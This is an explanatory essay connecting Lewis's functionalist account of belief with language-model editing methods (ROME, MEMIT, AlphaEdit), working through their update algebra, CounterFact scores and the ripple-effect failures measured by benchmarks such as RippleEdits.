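# Do edited facts behave like beliefs? What ripple failures after model editing show about language models

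## What it means for part of a model to hold a belief

Model editing techniques change a single fact that a trained language model outputs, without retraining the model. The best-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, rewrite a small share of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In a common example, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" before the edit and "Rome" after it. If the Tower is in Rome, then it is also in Italy, the river of its city is the Tiber, and a tourist who wants to see it should not book a hotel in Paris. Researchers call these further changes the ripple effect of the edit. Edited models often miss many of them. A model that gives the new fact but answers related questions as though the Tower were still in Paris shows a ripple failure.

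A ripple failure is a defect in an engineer's tool, but it also bears on a question from the philosophy of mind about what makes something inside a system a belief. If the rewritten weights held the model's belief about the Tower, it is puzzling that so few of the belief's consequences changed with it. Perhaps the weights held only part of the belief, or perhaps they only helped the model retrieve an answer to one kind of question. Choosing among these descriptions requires a rough picture of how a language model works internally and an account of belief that does not presuppose a brain.

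### Defining a belief by what it does

Functionalism is the view that what makes a state a pain, a desire or a belief is the role it plays in a system, whatever the state is made of. *Functionalism* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the standard example of pain, which bodily injury tends to cause and which tends in turn to cause anxiety, wincing and a desire to be rid of it. On this view, a creature without human nerves is in pain if one of its states plays this role.

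The philosopher Frank Ramsey supplied the technique for turning the idea into a definition. He proposed replacing the new terms that a scientific theory introduces with variables. Lewis built a general method of definition on that proposal in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) and applied the method to the mind in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972).

Lewis explains it with a detective who reconstructs a murder for a group of guests. X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr. Body; Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The guests know nothing about X except what X does in the story. Suppose they then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did exactly these things, and that no other three people did. They have to conclude that X is Plum, because the story defines three roles and these three people occupy them.

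On Lewis's view, commonsense psychology works like the detective's story. It consists of platitudes about how mental states connect with one another, with what people perceive and with what they do. Lewis calls it a myth that anyone invented commonsense psychology as a theory, but his working hypothesis is that mental words mean what they would mean if the myth were true.

Here is a fragment of such a theory for the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris:

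- Trustworthy reports that the Tower is in Paris tend to produce the belief that it is in Paris, and good evidence that it stands elsewhere tends to end that belief.
- The belief tends to make a person answer "Paris" to the question where the Tower is.
- The belief that the Tower is in Paris, together with the belief that Paris is in France, tends to produce the belief that the Tower is in France.
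- The belief that the Tower is in Paris, together with a desire to see the Tower, tends to make a person travel to Paris.

The fragment contains four mental terms. Write *x* for the belief that the Tower is in Paris, *y* for the belief that Paris is in France, *z* for the belief that the Tower is in France and *d* for the desire to see it. Then join the sentences with "and", and put "there exist" in front:

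> ∃*x* ∃*y* ∃*z* ∃*d* (trustworthy reports that the Tower is in Paris tend to cause *x* & good evidence that it stands elsewhere tends to end *x* & *x* tends to cause the answer "Paris" to the question where the Tower is & *x* and *y* together tend to cause *z* & *x* and *d* together tend to cause travel to Paris)

This is the Ramsey sentence of the fragment. It omits the words "belief" and "desire" and says only that there are four states, of some kind, with these causes and effects. Lewis turns this into a definition by adding that exactly one set of states fits. If *T*[*x*, *y*, *z*, *d*] abbreviates the formula in brackets, the belief that the Tower is in Paris is the first member of the only quadruple that satisfies *T*.

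Four platitudes are far too few to identify these states. The fragment specifies *y* only as something that combines with *x* to yield *z*, and many states might do that. The full theory would identify each state by its links to many others. As *How to Define Theoretical Terms* points out, a stronger theory is less likely to fit several sets of states, but more likely to fit none.

People can also believe indefinitely many things, so a separate variable for each belief would be hopeless. In a footnote, Lewis suggests treating belief as one state that relates a person to propositions, much as temperature relates an object to numbers. The platitudes then take a general form. For example, for any propositions *p* and *q*, someone who believes *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, tends to come to believe *q*. The belief about the Tower is this same relation to the proposition "the Eiffel Tower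 is in Paris". Its role therefore follows the same pattern as beliefs about any other subject, and a state that connected with nothing beyond direct questions about the Tower would fit that role poorly.

### Role and occupant

The belief role is the pattern of causes and effects, and its occupant is the internal state, or collection of states, that plays that role in a given system. Lewis uses this distinction to argue that mental states are brain states. Mental state M is, by definition, the state that occupies a certain causal role. If physiologists discover that neural state N occupies that role, it follows that M is N, so we don't need to assume the identity as a further hypothesis.

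The same argument applies to a language model. The belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is whatever plays a certain role, and a particular set of weights plays that role, so those weights are the belief. The first premise comes from the meaning of "belief", but the second is empirical, and editing experiments provide evidence about it.

Lewis allows that the occupant of a role may differ from one species to another, or even from one person to another, so being made of numbers in a computer does not rule a state out. He also allows for small errors. If the detective put Y in the attic at 11:17 when the right time was 11:37, his story is strictly true of nobody, but "Y" still names the person who very nearly fits it. Similarly, Lewis's theory of mind requires most of the platitudes to hold but allows that a few may fail. A state that plays most of a belief's role can therefore still be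 the belief. Lewis does not settle how much of the role is enough, but he remarks that a near fit is hard to analyse and easy to understand.

If two different trios fit the detective's story equally well, Lewis is inclined to call the story false and say that X, Y and Z name nobody. A model in which two separate mechanisms each fully played the role of a belief would raise the same problem, unless we counted the pair as a single occupant of that role.

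Functionalists disagree about what the word "belief" refers to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, realizer functionalists, including Lewis in his early work, identify a mental state with whatever plays its functional role, while role functionalists identify it with the higher-level property of having something that plays that role. Both views require something in the system to play the role, which is what matters for the question about edited weights.

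### What a text-only system can show

People display their beliefs by pointing, walking and buying tickets as well as by talking. A language model on its own only produces text, but a fair amount of the belief role can show up in text:

- Answering: the model gives "Paris" when a user asks where the Tower is, however the user words the question.
- Inference: it combines this with other things it states, and so places the Tower in France and in the same city as the Louvre.
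- Revision on evidence: after reading a credible report that engineers have rebuilt the Tower in Rome, it changes its answer.
- Guidance of action: when a user wants an itinerary that takes in the Tower, it plans a trip to Paris although nobody raised the question of where the Tower is.

Of these features of belief, guiding action is the weakest in a bare model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, observe that such a model has no clear preferences and only outputs probabilities for the next word. Systems that add memory and planning to a model do more.

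Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to test several parts of the role together in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*. They started from a philosophical list of what to expect of a believer, which includes sensitivity to new information, the ability to combine pieces of information, and some degree of logical consistency. When they changed a model's verdict on one sentence, they also checked whether it accepted the sentences that followed from the change and kept its verdicts on unrelated ones. A model that comes to accept "A viper is a vertebrate" should also accept "A viper has a brain", but its verdict on "A viper is venomous" should not change. The models' answers agreed across paraphrases less than 70 percent of the time, and their consistency under entailment was mixed. These results are dated, since the models had only about 100 million parameters, but the scoring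 method is still in use.

Hase and colleagues judged models by their outputs. Herrmann and Levinstein look at the internals instead, because they argue that behavioural evidence about a language model is poor and access to its internals is excellent. A researcher can read every number in the network, change any of them and run the same prompt again. A common tool is a probe, a small separate model used to predict from the network's internal state whether the network treats a sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

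One criterion is accuracy. On subjects where the model ought to know the facts, the beliefs a probe finds should mostly be true, since otherwise these supposed beliefs could not help explain why the model performs well. But a probe can easily be accurate for the wrong reason. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that did very well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences ("Paris is not the capital of France"), accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent.

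To be coherent, the readings should stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence, extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", and roughly follow the rules of logic, or the laws of probability if the model has degrees of confidence. Coherence alone is also weak evidence, because many properties other than truth form a coherent pattern, such as being both true and easy to verify.

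The uniformity criterion requires that the same method of reading the internal state work across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers or plants. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this is partly for researchers' convenience. A model might track the truth using different mechanisms for different topics, and it would then have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of truth.

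The last requirement is use, meaning that the model has to draw on the representation, in a way that suits a belief, when it produces its output. To test this, a researcher has to intervene on the model. In one imagined case, a model advises someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The researcher finds the internal state that stands for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and pushes it toward "false". If the advice changes from the umbrella to the newspaper, that is evidence that the model was using the state as a belief.

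These criteria only partly match the parts of the commonsense role. Coherence covers much of what inference involves, and use covers the guidance of action. Accuracy corresponds loosely to answering, but it applies to what a probe decodes rather than to the model's output. Uniformity has no counterpart in the platitudes. Revision on evidence has no matching criterion, because Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs at one time should relate to its beliefs at another, and they hesitate to demand stability while someone is changing the weights. Editing changes the weights, but coherence concerns a model's beliefs at a single time, so it still applies after the edit. The edited model should not place the Tower in Rome, Rome in Italy and the Tower in France.

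### Three claims to keep apart

Talk of "editing a model's beliefs" tends to run together three claims:

1. The model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.
2. Some internal state of the model occupies the role of that belief.
3. The edited site, that is, the set of weights that an editing method changes, is that state.

On Lewis's account, a model has the belief if and only if one of its internal states plays the role of that belief. Other accounts don't require such a state, so a model might have the belief without one. Even if there is such a state, it might not be at the edited site.

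*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) gives an unusually clear example of the latter possibility. It discusses the simulated characters that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a virtual town called Smallville. Each character has a file of English sentences recording what it has observed, and a program feeds the relevant sentences to a language model, which plans the character's day. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the best candidate for a character's belief that *p* is a sentence in the file with *p* as its content. They add that Lewis's functionalism would seem to count such states as beliefs almost directly, because the designers made the sentences work in line with the platitudes about belief. If that is right, a character whose file contains "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", and who plans accordingly, believes that the Tower is in Rome, even if the underlying language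 model completes the usual prompt with "Paris". A researcher who edited the weights and saw no change in the character's travel plans would have learned that the belief was not in those weights, but would have no evidence that the character lacked the belief.

The two claims also require different evidence. A wide range of behaviour can support the claim that the model believes something, but showing that a particular set of weights is the belief requires evidence that those weights are responsible for that range of behaviour.

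### The parts of a transformer

Almost all the models in the editing literature are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) called an embedding. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers and outputs a probability for every possible next token. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability.

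Each layer performs two operations. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "Tower" can include information from "Eiffel", and the vector at the final "of" can include information from every word before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network that processes each token's vector separately. It typically multiplies the vector by one matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

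Attention and the MLP both add their results to the vector they started from. If *h* is the vector at one token, a typical layer does the following, leaving aside some rescaling:

> *h* ← *h* + attention(*h*, vectors at earlier tokens)
>
> *h* ← *h* + MLP(*h*)

Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds to it stays available to higher layers unless one of them cancels it. The prediction depends only on the vector at the last token after the last layer, so any information about the Tower that affects the prediction has to reach that position by then. Within a single pass, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones.

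A model's weights are matrices that stay the same from one prompt to the next, while its activations are vectors that it computes afresh for each prompt. Probes read activations, whereas ROME and MEMIT change weights, usually those of the MLP in one or a few layers. This is loosely like the difference between what someone believes even while asleep and the thought that comes up when a friend asks. Herrmann and Levinstein developed their criteria for activations, and the criteria apply to edited weights through the activations those weights help produce.

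Researchers who edit facts usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is in the city of, Paris). This format suits a model that predicts the next token, because the subject and relation form the prompt and the object is the expected continuation. Hase and colleagues drew some of their data from a collection of such triples, with entries such as "Mary Good has relation 'award received' to" for the model to complete. An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object, for example changing Paris to Rome in the Eiffel Tower triple. The new triple does not mention Italy, so to infer that the tower is in Italy, the model has to combine it with another triple, (Rome, is in the country of, Italy), which the edit is supposed to leave unchanged.

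### Why editing looks like a test of belief

If a belief is whatever state has the right causes and effects, an obvious way to test whether a state is the belief is to change it and watch the effects. Suppose a researcher suspects that certain weights are the model's belief about where the Tower stands. She rewrites them until the model answers "Rome" and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, including whatever lets it state that Rome is in Italy. If those weights did play the role of the belief, the new content should combine with the model's other beliefs as the old content did, so the answers about the country, the river and the tourist's hotel should change along with the answer about the city. The test depends on these further answers because she adjusted the weights specifically to produce "Rome". A probe may pick up a pattern that merely accompanies truth, whereas this procedure,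 like the umbrella case, changes the suspected state and checks what depends on it.

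## How ROME and MEMIT locate and rewrite a fact

To run this test, a researcher has to choose weights that might store the fact, then find new values for them that make the model answer "Rome". ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) provides a procedure for each step. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, working mainly with GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. MEMIT and AlphaEdit use most of the same method but compute the new weights differently.

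### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a method for finding the activations that matter most when a model recalls a fact. It compares three kinds of run on the same prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of".

1. In the clean run, the researcher feeds in the prompt unaltered. She records the vector at every token and layer, and the probability of "Paris".
2. In the corrupted run, she adds random noise to the embeddings of the tokens that make up "Eiffel Tower". The model loses much of the information about which building the sentence concerns, and the probability of "Paris" falls.
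3. In the restored run, she adds the noise again but puts back the clean vector at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation proceeds as usual. If "Paris" becomes more probable again, the restored vector carried information that the answer depends on.

The total effect of the noise is the drop in probability from the clean run to the corrupted run. The indirect effect of the restored vector is the amount of that lost probability recovered in the restored run. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer produces a map of where the model carries the information that leads to the answer.

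Meng and colleagues made such maps for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0 percent in the clean runs and about 8.5 percent in the corrupted ones. As expected, restoring some vectors near the end of the computation recovered much of the loss. They also discovered an earlier site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject ("Tower" in the example), where restoring a single vector from around layer 15 recovered between a third and a half of the lost probability. The gain is 8.7 percentage points in the paper's main text but about 6.5 in an appendix, which gives a rise to 15.0 percent.

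Both attention and the MLPs add to the vector at "Tower", so Meng and colleagues measured their contributions separately. Restoring the output of one MLP or one attention module had almost no effect, which suggests that the information builds up over several layers. Restoring the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers together at the last subject token recovered 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

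When they also held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values, a clean vector restored in a low layer lost its effect. Vectors restored in higher layers kept most of their effect, and freezing attention in the same way made no comparable difference. A natural interpretation is that the low layers establish that the text is about the Eiffel Tower, and the MLPs in the middle layers use this to add facts about the Tower.

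Some prompts differ from the average pattern. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not the last word of the name, and for some prompts no position stood out. But the same average pattern also appeared in smaller versions of GPT-2 and in two larger models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion).

### An MLP layer as a store of keys and values

Causal tracing works on activations, but an edit has to change weights. To connect the two, Meng and colleagues relied on a particular interpretation of what MLP weights do.

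The second of the two matrices in an MLP, *W*, takes in a vector called the key, *k*, and outputs a vector called the value, *v*, so that *v* = *Wk*. In this picture, the first half of the MLP turns the vector at "Tower" into a key that identifies the Eiffel Tower, and *W* turns that key into a value that holds some of the Tower's attributes, including its location. The layer adds this value to the residual stream, and attention in higher layers copies the attributes the prompt requires to the last token.

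One matrix can hold many such pairs. Suppose there are two keys, *k*₁ and *k*₂, each of length 1, with values *v*₁ and *v*₂, and let

> *W* = *v*₁*k*₁ᵀ + *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ

Multiplying *W* by *k*₁ gives *v*₁ + (*k*₂·*k*₁)*v*₂. The dot product *k*₂·*k*₁ measures how closely the two keys point in the same direction. If they are at right angles, the dot product is zero and the result is exactly *v*₁. Otherwise the result also includes some of *v*₂.

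The general idea comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which treats each unit of the MLP as a separate memory cell that responds to some pattern in the text and promotes the words that tend to follow it. ROME instead treats the whole matrix *W* as the memory and the whole vector *k* as the key, so a fact doesn't have to belong to any particular unit.

Any matrix can be described as a memory of this kind. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same algebra to several matrices inside Mamba, a non-transformer language model architecture. Evidence that a matrix stores facts therefore has to come from tracing and from what happens after an edit, not from the fact that the algebra applies to it.

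### The ROME update

Let *k*∗ be the key for the Eiffel Tower and *v*∗ a value that will make the model output "Rome". ROME finds a new matrix *Ŵ* that maps *k*∗ to *v*∗ and otherwise changes the memory as little as possible.

Collect all the keys that the layer already stores as the columns of a matrix *K*, and their values as the columns of *V*. ROME assumes that training left *W* at the best least-squares fit, meaning that *W* minimizes ‖*WK* − *V*‖², the sum of the squared errors over all the stored pairs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

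> *WKK*ᵀ = *VK*ᵀ

The edited matrix should minimize the same sum, but under the condition that *Ŵk*∗ = *v*∗. The standard way to handle such a condition is to introduce a vector of multipliers, Λ, which changes the equation to

> *ŴKK*ᵀ = *VK*ᵀ + Λ*k*∗ᵀ

Subtract the first equation from the second and write *C* for *KK*ᵀ. Most terms cancel, leaving (*Ŵ* − *W*)*C* = Λ*k*∗ᵀ, and therefore

> *Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ

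Multiplying both sides by *k*∗ and requiring the result to be *v*∗ fixes the multipliers:

> Λ = (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗)

The numerator is the gap between the value the layer should now produce for the Tower and the value it produced before. The change to *W* is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name. For any key, the edit can only move the output along the direction of that gap, by an amount that depends on the key.

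Nobody has a list of the keys a trained model stores, but the formula only uses *C*, and the overall scale of *C* cancels out. Meng and colleagues estimated *C* from 100,000 keys recorded while GPT-2 XL processed Wikipedia articles. "Keeping other facts fixed" therefore means limiting the average disturbance over ordinary text, without checking any individual fact.

To find *k*∗, ROME runs the model on a few dozen short random passages, each ending in the subject's name, and averages the keys at the last token of the name. Information in a transformer flows only from left to right, so this key cannot depend on the words after the name. The edited layer therefore produces *v*∗ at "Tower" whether the sentence continues "is in the city of" or "was designed by".

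To find *v*∗, ROME kept the weights fixed and adjusted the layer's output vector by gradient descent, a method of improving numbers in small steps, to make "Rome" as probable as possible after the editing prompt. A second term in the objective kept the model's continuations of "The Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they had been, so that the model would still describe the Tower as a tower. This did not always work. After an edit that credited the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

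Neither term includes Italy, the Tiber or hotels. If *v*∗ leads the model to these answers too, that is because a vector that is good at producing "Rome" also contains what the later layers use to produce them.

### An example in two dimensions

A small invented example shows which other phrases an edit reaches. Let keys and values have two coordinates each. In the values, the first coordinate favours "Paris" and the second favours "Rome". Take *C* to be the identity matrix, which removes it from the formula. For any key *k*, the edited layer then returns

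> *Ŵk* = *Wk* + ((*k*∗·*k*) / (*k*∗·*k*∗)) (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗)

The fraction is the overlap between *k* and *k*∗, scaled so that *k*∗ itself gets 1.

Suppose that before the edit *W* sends a key (*a*, *b*) to the value (*a* + 0.5*b*, 0), so every phrase favours "Paris" to some degree. Let the Tower's key *k*∗ be (1, 0), which *W* sends to (1, 0), and let the new value *v*∗ be (0, 1). The gap is (−1, 1), and the edited matrix sends (*a*, *b*) to (0.5*b*, *a*). Here are three phrases with their keys:

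| Phrase | Key | Overlap with *k*∗ | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| the Louvre | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| Gustave Eiffel's best-known tower | (0, 1) | 0 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

How much the edit changes a subject's value depends on how similar its key is to *k*∗, not on what the new fact implies. The Louvre receives 60 percent of the edit and shifts toward Rome, although moving the Tower gives no reason to move the museum. "Gustave Eiffel's best-known tower" refers to the building that moved, but its value stays the same because its key has no overlap with *k*∗.

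In a real model, *C* is not the identity. The overlap becomes *k*∗ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k* divided by *k*∗ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*∗, which gives less weight to directions common to many stored keys. This reduces the spillover, but how much of the edit each phrase receives still depends on the geometry of the keys. The change is proportional to the overlap only at the output of the edited matrix, because later layers are nonlinear and may amplify a small change or suppress a large one.

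The edit affects some related questions more than others. A question about the Tower's country names the Tower, so its key is close to *k*∗ and the edit applies almost in full. Whether the model then answers "Italy" depends on the content of *v*∗ and on the later layers. But a question that describes the Tower without naming it may produce a quite different key and receive none of the edit. A reversed statement may also receive none of it. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" require two separate edits.

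### MEMIT: several layers and thousands of facts

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and its edits start to interfere with one another as they accumulate in the same model. On GPT-J, performance began to decline at 32 edits. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT to insert thousands of facts together.

MEMIT gives up the strict condition that *Ŵk*∗ must equal *v*∗. It puts the old pairs and the new pairs into one sum of squared errors and minimizes the total. If *K*₁ holds the new keys and *R* holds the gap for each of them, the change to *W* is

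> Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here *C*₀ is the same kind of estimate as *C*, multiplied by a number that sets how much weight the old facts get. In the two-dimensional example, with *C*₀ equal to the identity, this formula moves the Tower only halfway, from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). A larger *C*₀ would protect the old facts better and move the Tower less.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, it edits the MLPs in layers 3 to 8, a range chosen using causal tracing. It first searches for a vector that would produce the new answer if it replaced the residual stream at the last subject token in layer 8. It then edits the layers in order, with layer 3 supplying a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 supplies the remainder. Because a change in one layer alters the input to the next, MEMIT recomputes the keys after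 each step. Editing only one layer gave worse results, and editing a group of late layers was considerably worse.

### AlphaEdit: protecting stored facts

New facts arrive over time, so a model may need repeated edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that repeated edits with ROME or MEMIT erode earlier edits and the model's other abilities, though more slowly with MEMIT. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) responded with *AlphaEdit*, which restricts the directions in which an edit may change the weights.

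Let *K*₀ be a matrix of keys for facts that should stay as they are. In practice, it comes from 100,000 facts drawn from Wikipedia. AlphaEdit computes a projection matrix *P* that removes from any update whatever would act on those keys, so that Δ*PK*₀ = 0. It follows that

> (*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀

The layer still gives the same values for all the protected keys. In real data, hardly any direction is completely free of stored keys, so AlphaEdit counts a direction as free if the keys have almost no component along it. Within the free directions, it fits the new facts by least squares, with one extra term that protects the facts from earlier rounds of editing and another that keeps the update small.

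The two-dimensional example shows a drawback of this protection. Suppose the Louvre's key is on the protected list. Ignoring the term that limits the size of the update, the edit now adds (*a* − 0.75*b*) times the gap (−1, 1) to the value for a key (*a*, *b*). The Tower still moves all the way to (0, 1), and the Louvre stays exactly at (1, 0). But the value for "Gustave Eiffel's best-known tower" changes from (0.5, 0) to (1.25, −0.75), so it points to Paris more strongly than before, when it should now point to Rome. Real layers have thousands of dimensions and so offer many more ways to avoid this effect. Even so, the projection cannot distinguish a fact that should stay the same from one that should change because of the edit, so it preserves both if they are on the protected list.

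### Scores on CounterFact

Meng and colleagues built a benchmark called CounterFact to measure whether ROME changes more than the wording of one answer. It contains 21,919 records, each of which asks for a false statement, such as one that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Each record comes with three main tests:

- Efficacy: after the editing prompt, is "Rome" more probable than "Paris"?
- Paraphrase (also called generalization): is "Rome" still more probable when the prompt has different wording? Some of these prompts also begin with an unrelated sentence.
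- Specificity: for other subjects that share the old answer, such as the Louvre, is "Paris" still more probable than "Rome"?

The specificity test uses related subjects because their keys are likely to be close to *k*∗, where an edit should leak most.

With one edit at a time, ROME scored 100.0 percent for efficacy on GPT-2 XL, 96.4 for paraphrase and 75.4 for specificity. Before editing, the model's scores were 22.2, 24.7 and 78.1. Ordinary training of a single layer on the new statement also scored 100.0 for efficacy, but it cut specificity to 40.4. When Meng and colleagues limited how much that training could change each weight, specificity recovered to 70.3, but paraphrase fell to 48.7. Of the methods they tested, only ROME did well on all three measures.

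All three methods have scores on GPT-J, though under different conditions:

| Method and number of edits | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| ROME, 1 fact | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| ROME, 10,000 facts one after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT, 10,000 facts at once | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| MEMIT, 2,000 facts in batches of 100 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
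| AlphaEdit, 2,000 facts in batches of 100 | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

AlphaEdit's advantage is larger on LLaMA3, a newer model with 8 billion parameters. Fang and colleagues report an efficacy of 98.9 percent after 2,000 edits, compared with 65.7 percent for MEMIT. Specificity still fell from 89.5 to 67.9 percent, despite the guarantee for protected keys. That guarantee covers only the sample of facts in *K*₀, and only approximately.

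Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated these experiments in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and obtained nearly the same three scores. When they continued past the original study's 3,000 edits, performance declined after about 5,000. The method also did worse on some newer models. On the smallest version of Llama 3.2, efficacy was 91.7 percent and specificity dropped from 85.1 to 60.0.

These tests are fairly lenient because they compare only two answers. A model that gave "Rome" a probability of 2 percent and "Paris" 1 percent would pass. ROME's margins were much larger. On GPT-2 XL, the new answer led the old one by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the editing prompt, but by 62.7 on paraphrases. None of the three tests covers facts that follow from the edit, such as the Tower's country, and researchers later built separate benchmarks to test these.

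### What the developers of ROME claimed about storage

Meng and colleagues hypothesized that a model stores what it associates with a subject in its middle-layer MLPs and retrieves it while processing the last token of the subject's name. They called this the localized factual association hypothesis. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. MEMIT is based on a modified version of the hypothesis, in which a range of MLP layers recalls a fact together and each layer adds a part.

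*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* combines tracing with editing. When the researchers applied ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL, it worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, roughly where tracing had found the strongest effects. They concluded that they understood "not only *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*".

They also tried the Eiffel Tower edit on attention weights in a late layer. The resulting model put the Tower in Rome when given the original prompt, but called it a symbol of France when asked what the Eiffel Tower was. The model edited with ROME called it the symbol of Rome and completed "The Eiffel Tower is right across from" with St. Peter's Basilica.

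The sample that mentions the basilica is stronger evidence, since the prompt didn't mention Rome. In another sample, the ROME-edited model wrote that the Tower was in "Rome, Italy". This is weaker evidence that the edit also changed what the model encodes about the Tower's country, because "Italy" is a likely next word after "Rome" whatever the weights encode about the Tower. A few samples also can't show how often such continuations occur.

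The claim is about associations between a subject, a relation and an object, so it is narrower than a claim about beliefs. A model has such an association if it reliably produces the object when given the subject and the relation. Beliefs also help us answer questions this way, but this is only a small part of what they do. Meng and colleagues did not study "other kinds of learned beliefs such as logical, spatial, or numerical knowledge". They also warn that after a successful edit, a model may generate guesses about new facts that are likely to be false.

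A successful ROME edit does not establish where the model stored the original association. ROME searches for a value that makes the model produce "Rome" and writes it into a layer the researcher chose in advance. If the edit works, that layer can hold an association that the rest of the model will use, but the old association with Paris may have been in another layer or spread across many. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that tracing results do not predict which layer is best to edit, so a match between tracing and editing is weak evidence of where the original association was stored.

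## What edited models fail to infer

Before ROME existed, researchers had already begun testing whether edited models draw conclusions from a new fact, and the models have missed a large share of those conclusions ever since.

### Entailed statements

In 2021, Hase and colleagues measured how often an edit carried over to an entailed statement, such as "A viper has a brain" after an edit to the model's verdict on "A viper is a vertebrate". Their models judged sentences true or false, and the edits corrected wrong verdicts. They compared ordinary gradient descent with two learned editors, separate networks that propose weight changes.

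All three methods corrected the edited verdict in nearly every case. The edited models then gave the right verdict on the entailed statement 72 to 76 percent of the time, depending on the method. Guessing between the two possible answers would be right about half the time, and the models were already right on 58 percent of the entailed statements before the edits, so even the best method added only about 17 points. After ten edits in a row, the scores fell to between 49 and 61 percent.

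The models were also inconsistent before editing. When they judged the first statement correctly, they judged the entailed one correctly 86 percent of the time. A model that denies that vipers have brains should also deny that they are vertebrates, but the models followed this reversed form of the rule in only 17 percent of cases.

Hase and colleagues also looked for changes that an edit should not have caused. They flipped a model's verdict on one statement at a time and recorded which other verdicts flipped with it. In a collection of 10,444 factual claims, the most influential 5 percent of edits each changed roughly 390 or more other verdicts. The researchers could not see why some statements were connected and others were not. The edits had wide effects, but these often had little to do with what the new statement implied.

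### The six criteria of RippleEdits

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "ripple effect" and a benchmark for it, RippleEdits. The abstract gives the benchmark's size as 5,000 edits, but the three subsets described in the text add up to 4,000: 2,000 recent facts from the public database Wikidata, 1,000 random facts, and 1,000 facts about popular subjects, meaning those with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. The recent edits insert true facts that may be too new for the model to have learned, while the random and popular edits replace a true fact with a false one.

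Each edit comes with 19 to 27 test questions on average, sorted under six criteria. All but one of these examples adapt the criteria to the Eiffel Tower:

- **Logical generalization:** the model respects the logic of the relation. Location is transitive, so if the Tower is in Rome and Rome is in Italy, the Tower is in Italy.
- **Compositionality I:** the model combines the edited fact with a fact about the new object. The river of the city where the Tower stands is now the Tiber.
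- **Compositionality II:** the model reaches the edited fact from a different subject. The best-known tower of Gustave Eiffel's company now stands in Rome.
- **Subject aliasing:** the edit also holds under other names for the subject. "La tour Eiffel" is in Rome too.
- **Preservation:** when a relation can have several objects, adding one leaves the others in place. After an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, the model should still list Tyka Nelson as a sibling.
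- **Relation specificity:** facts about the subject that do not depend on the edit stay the same, such as the year when workers completed the Tower.

The first four criteria mostly test whether the right things change, and the last two test whether the right things stay as they were.

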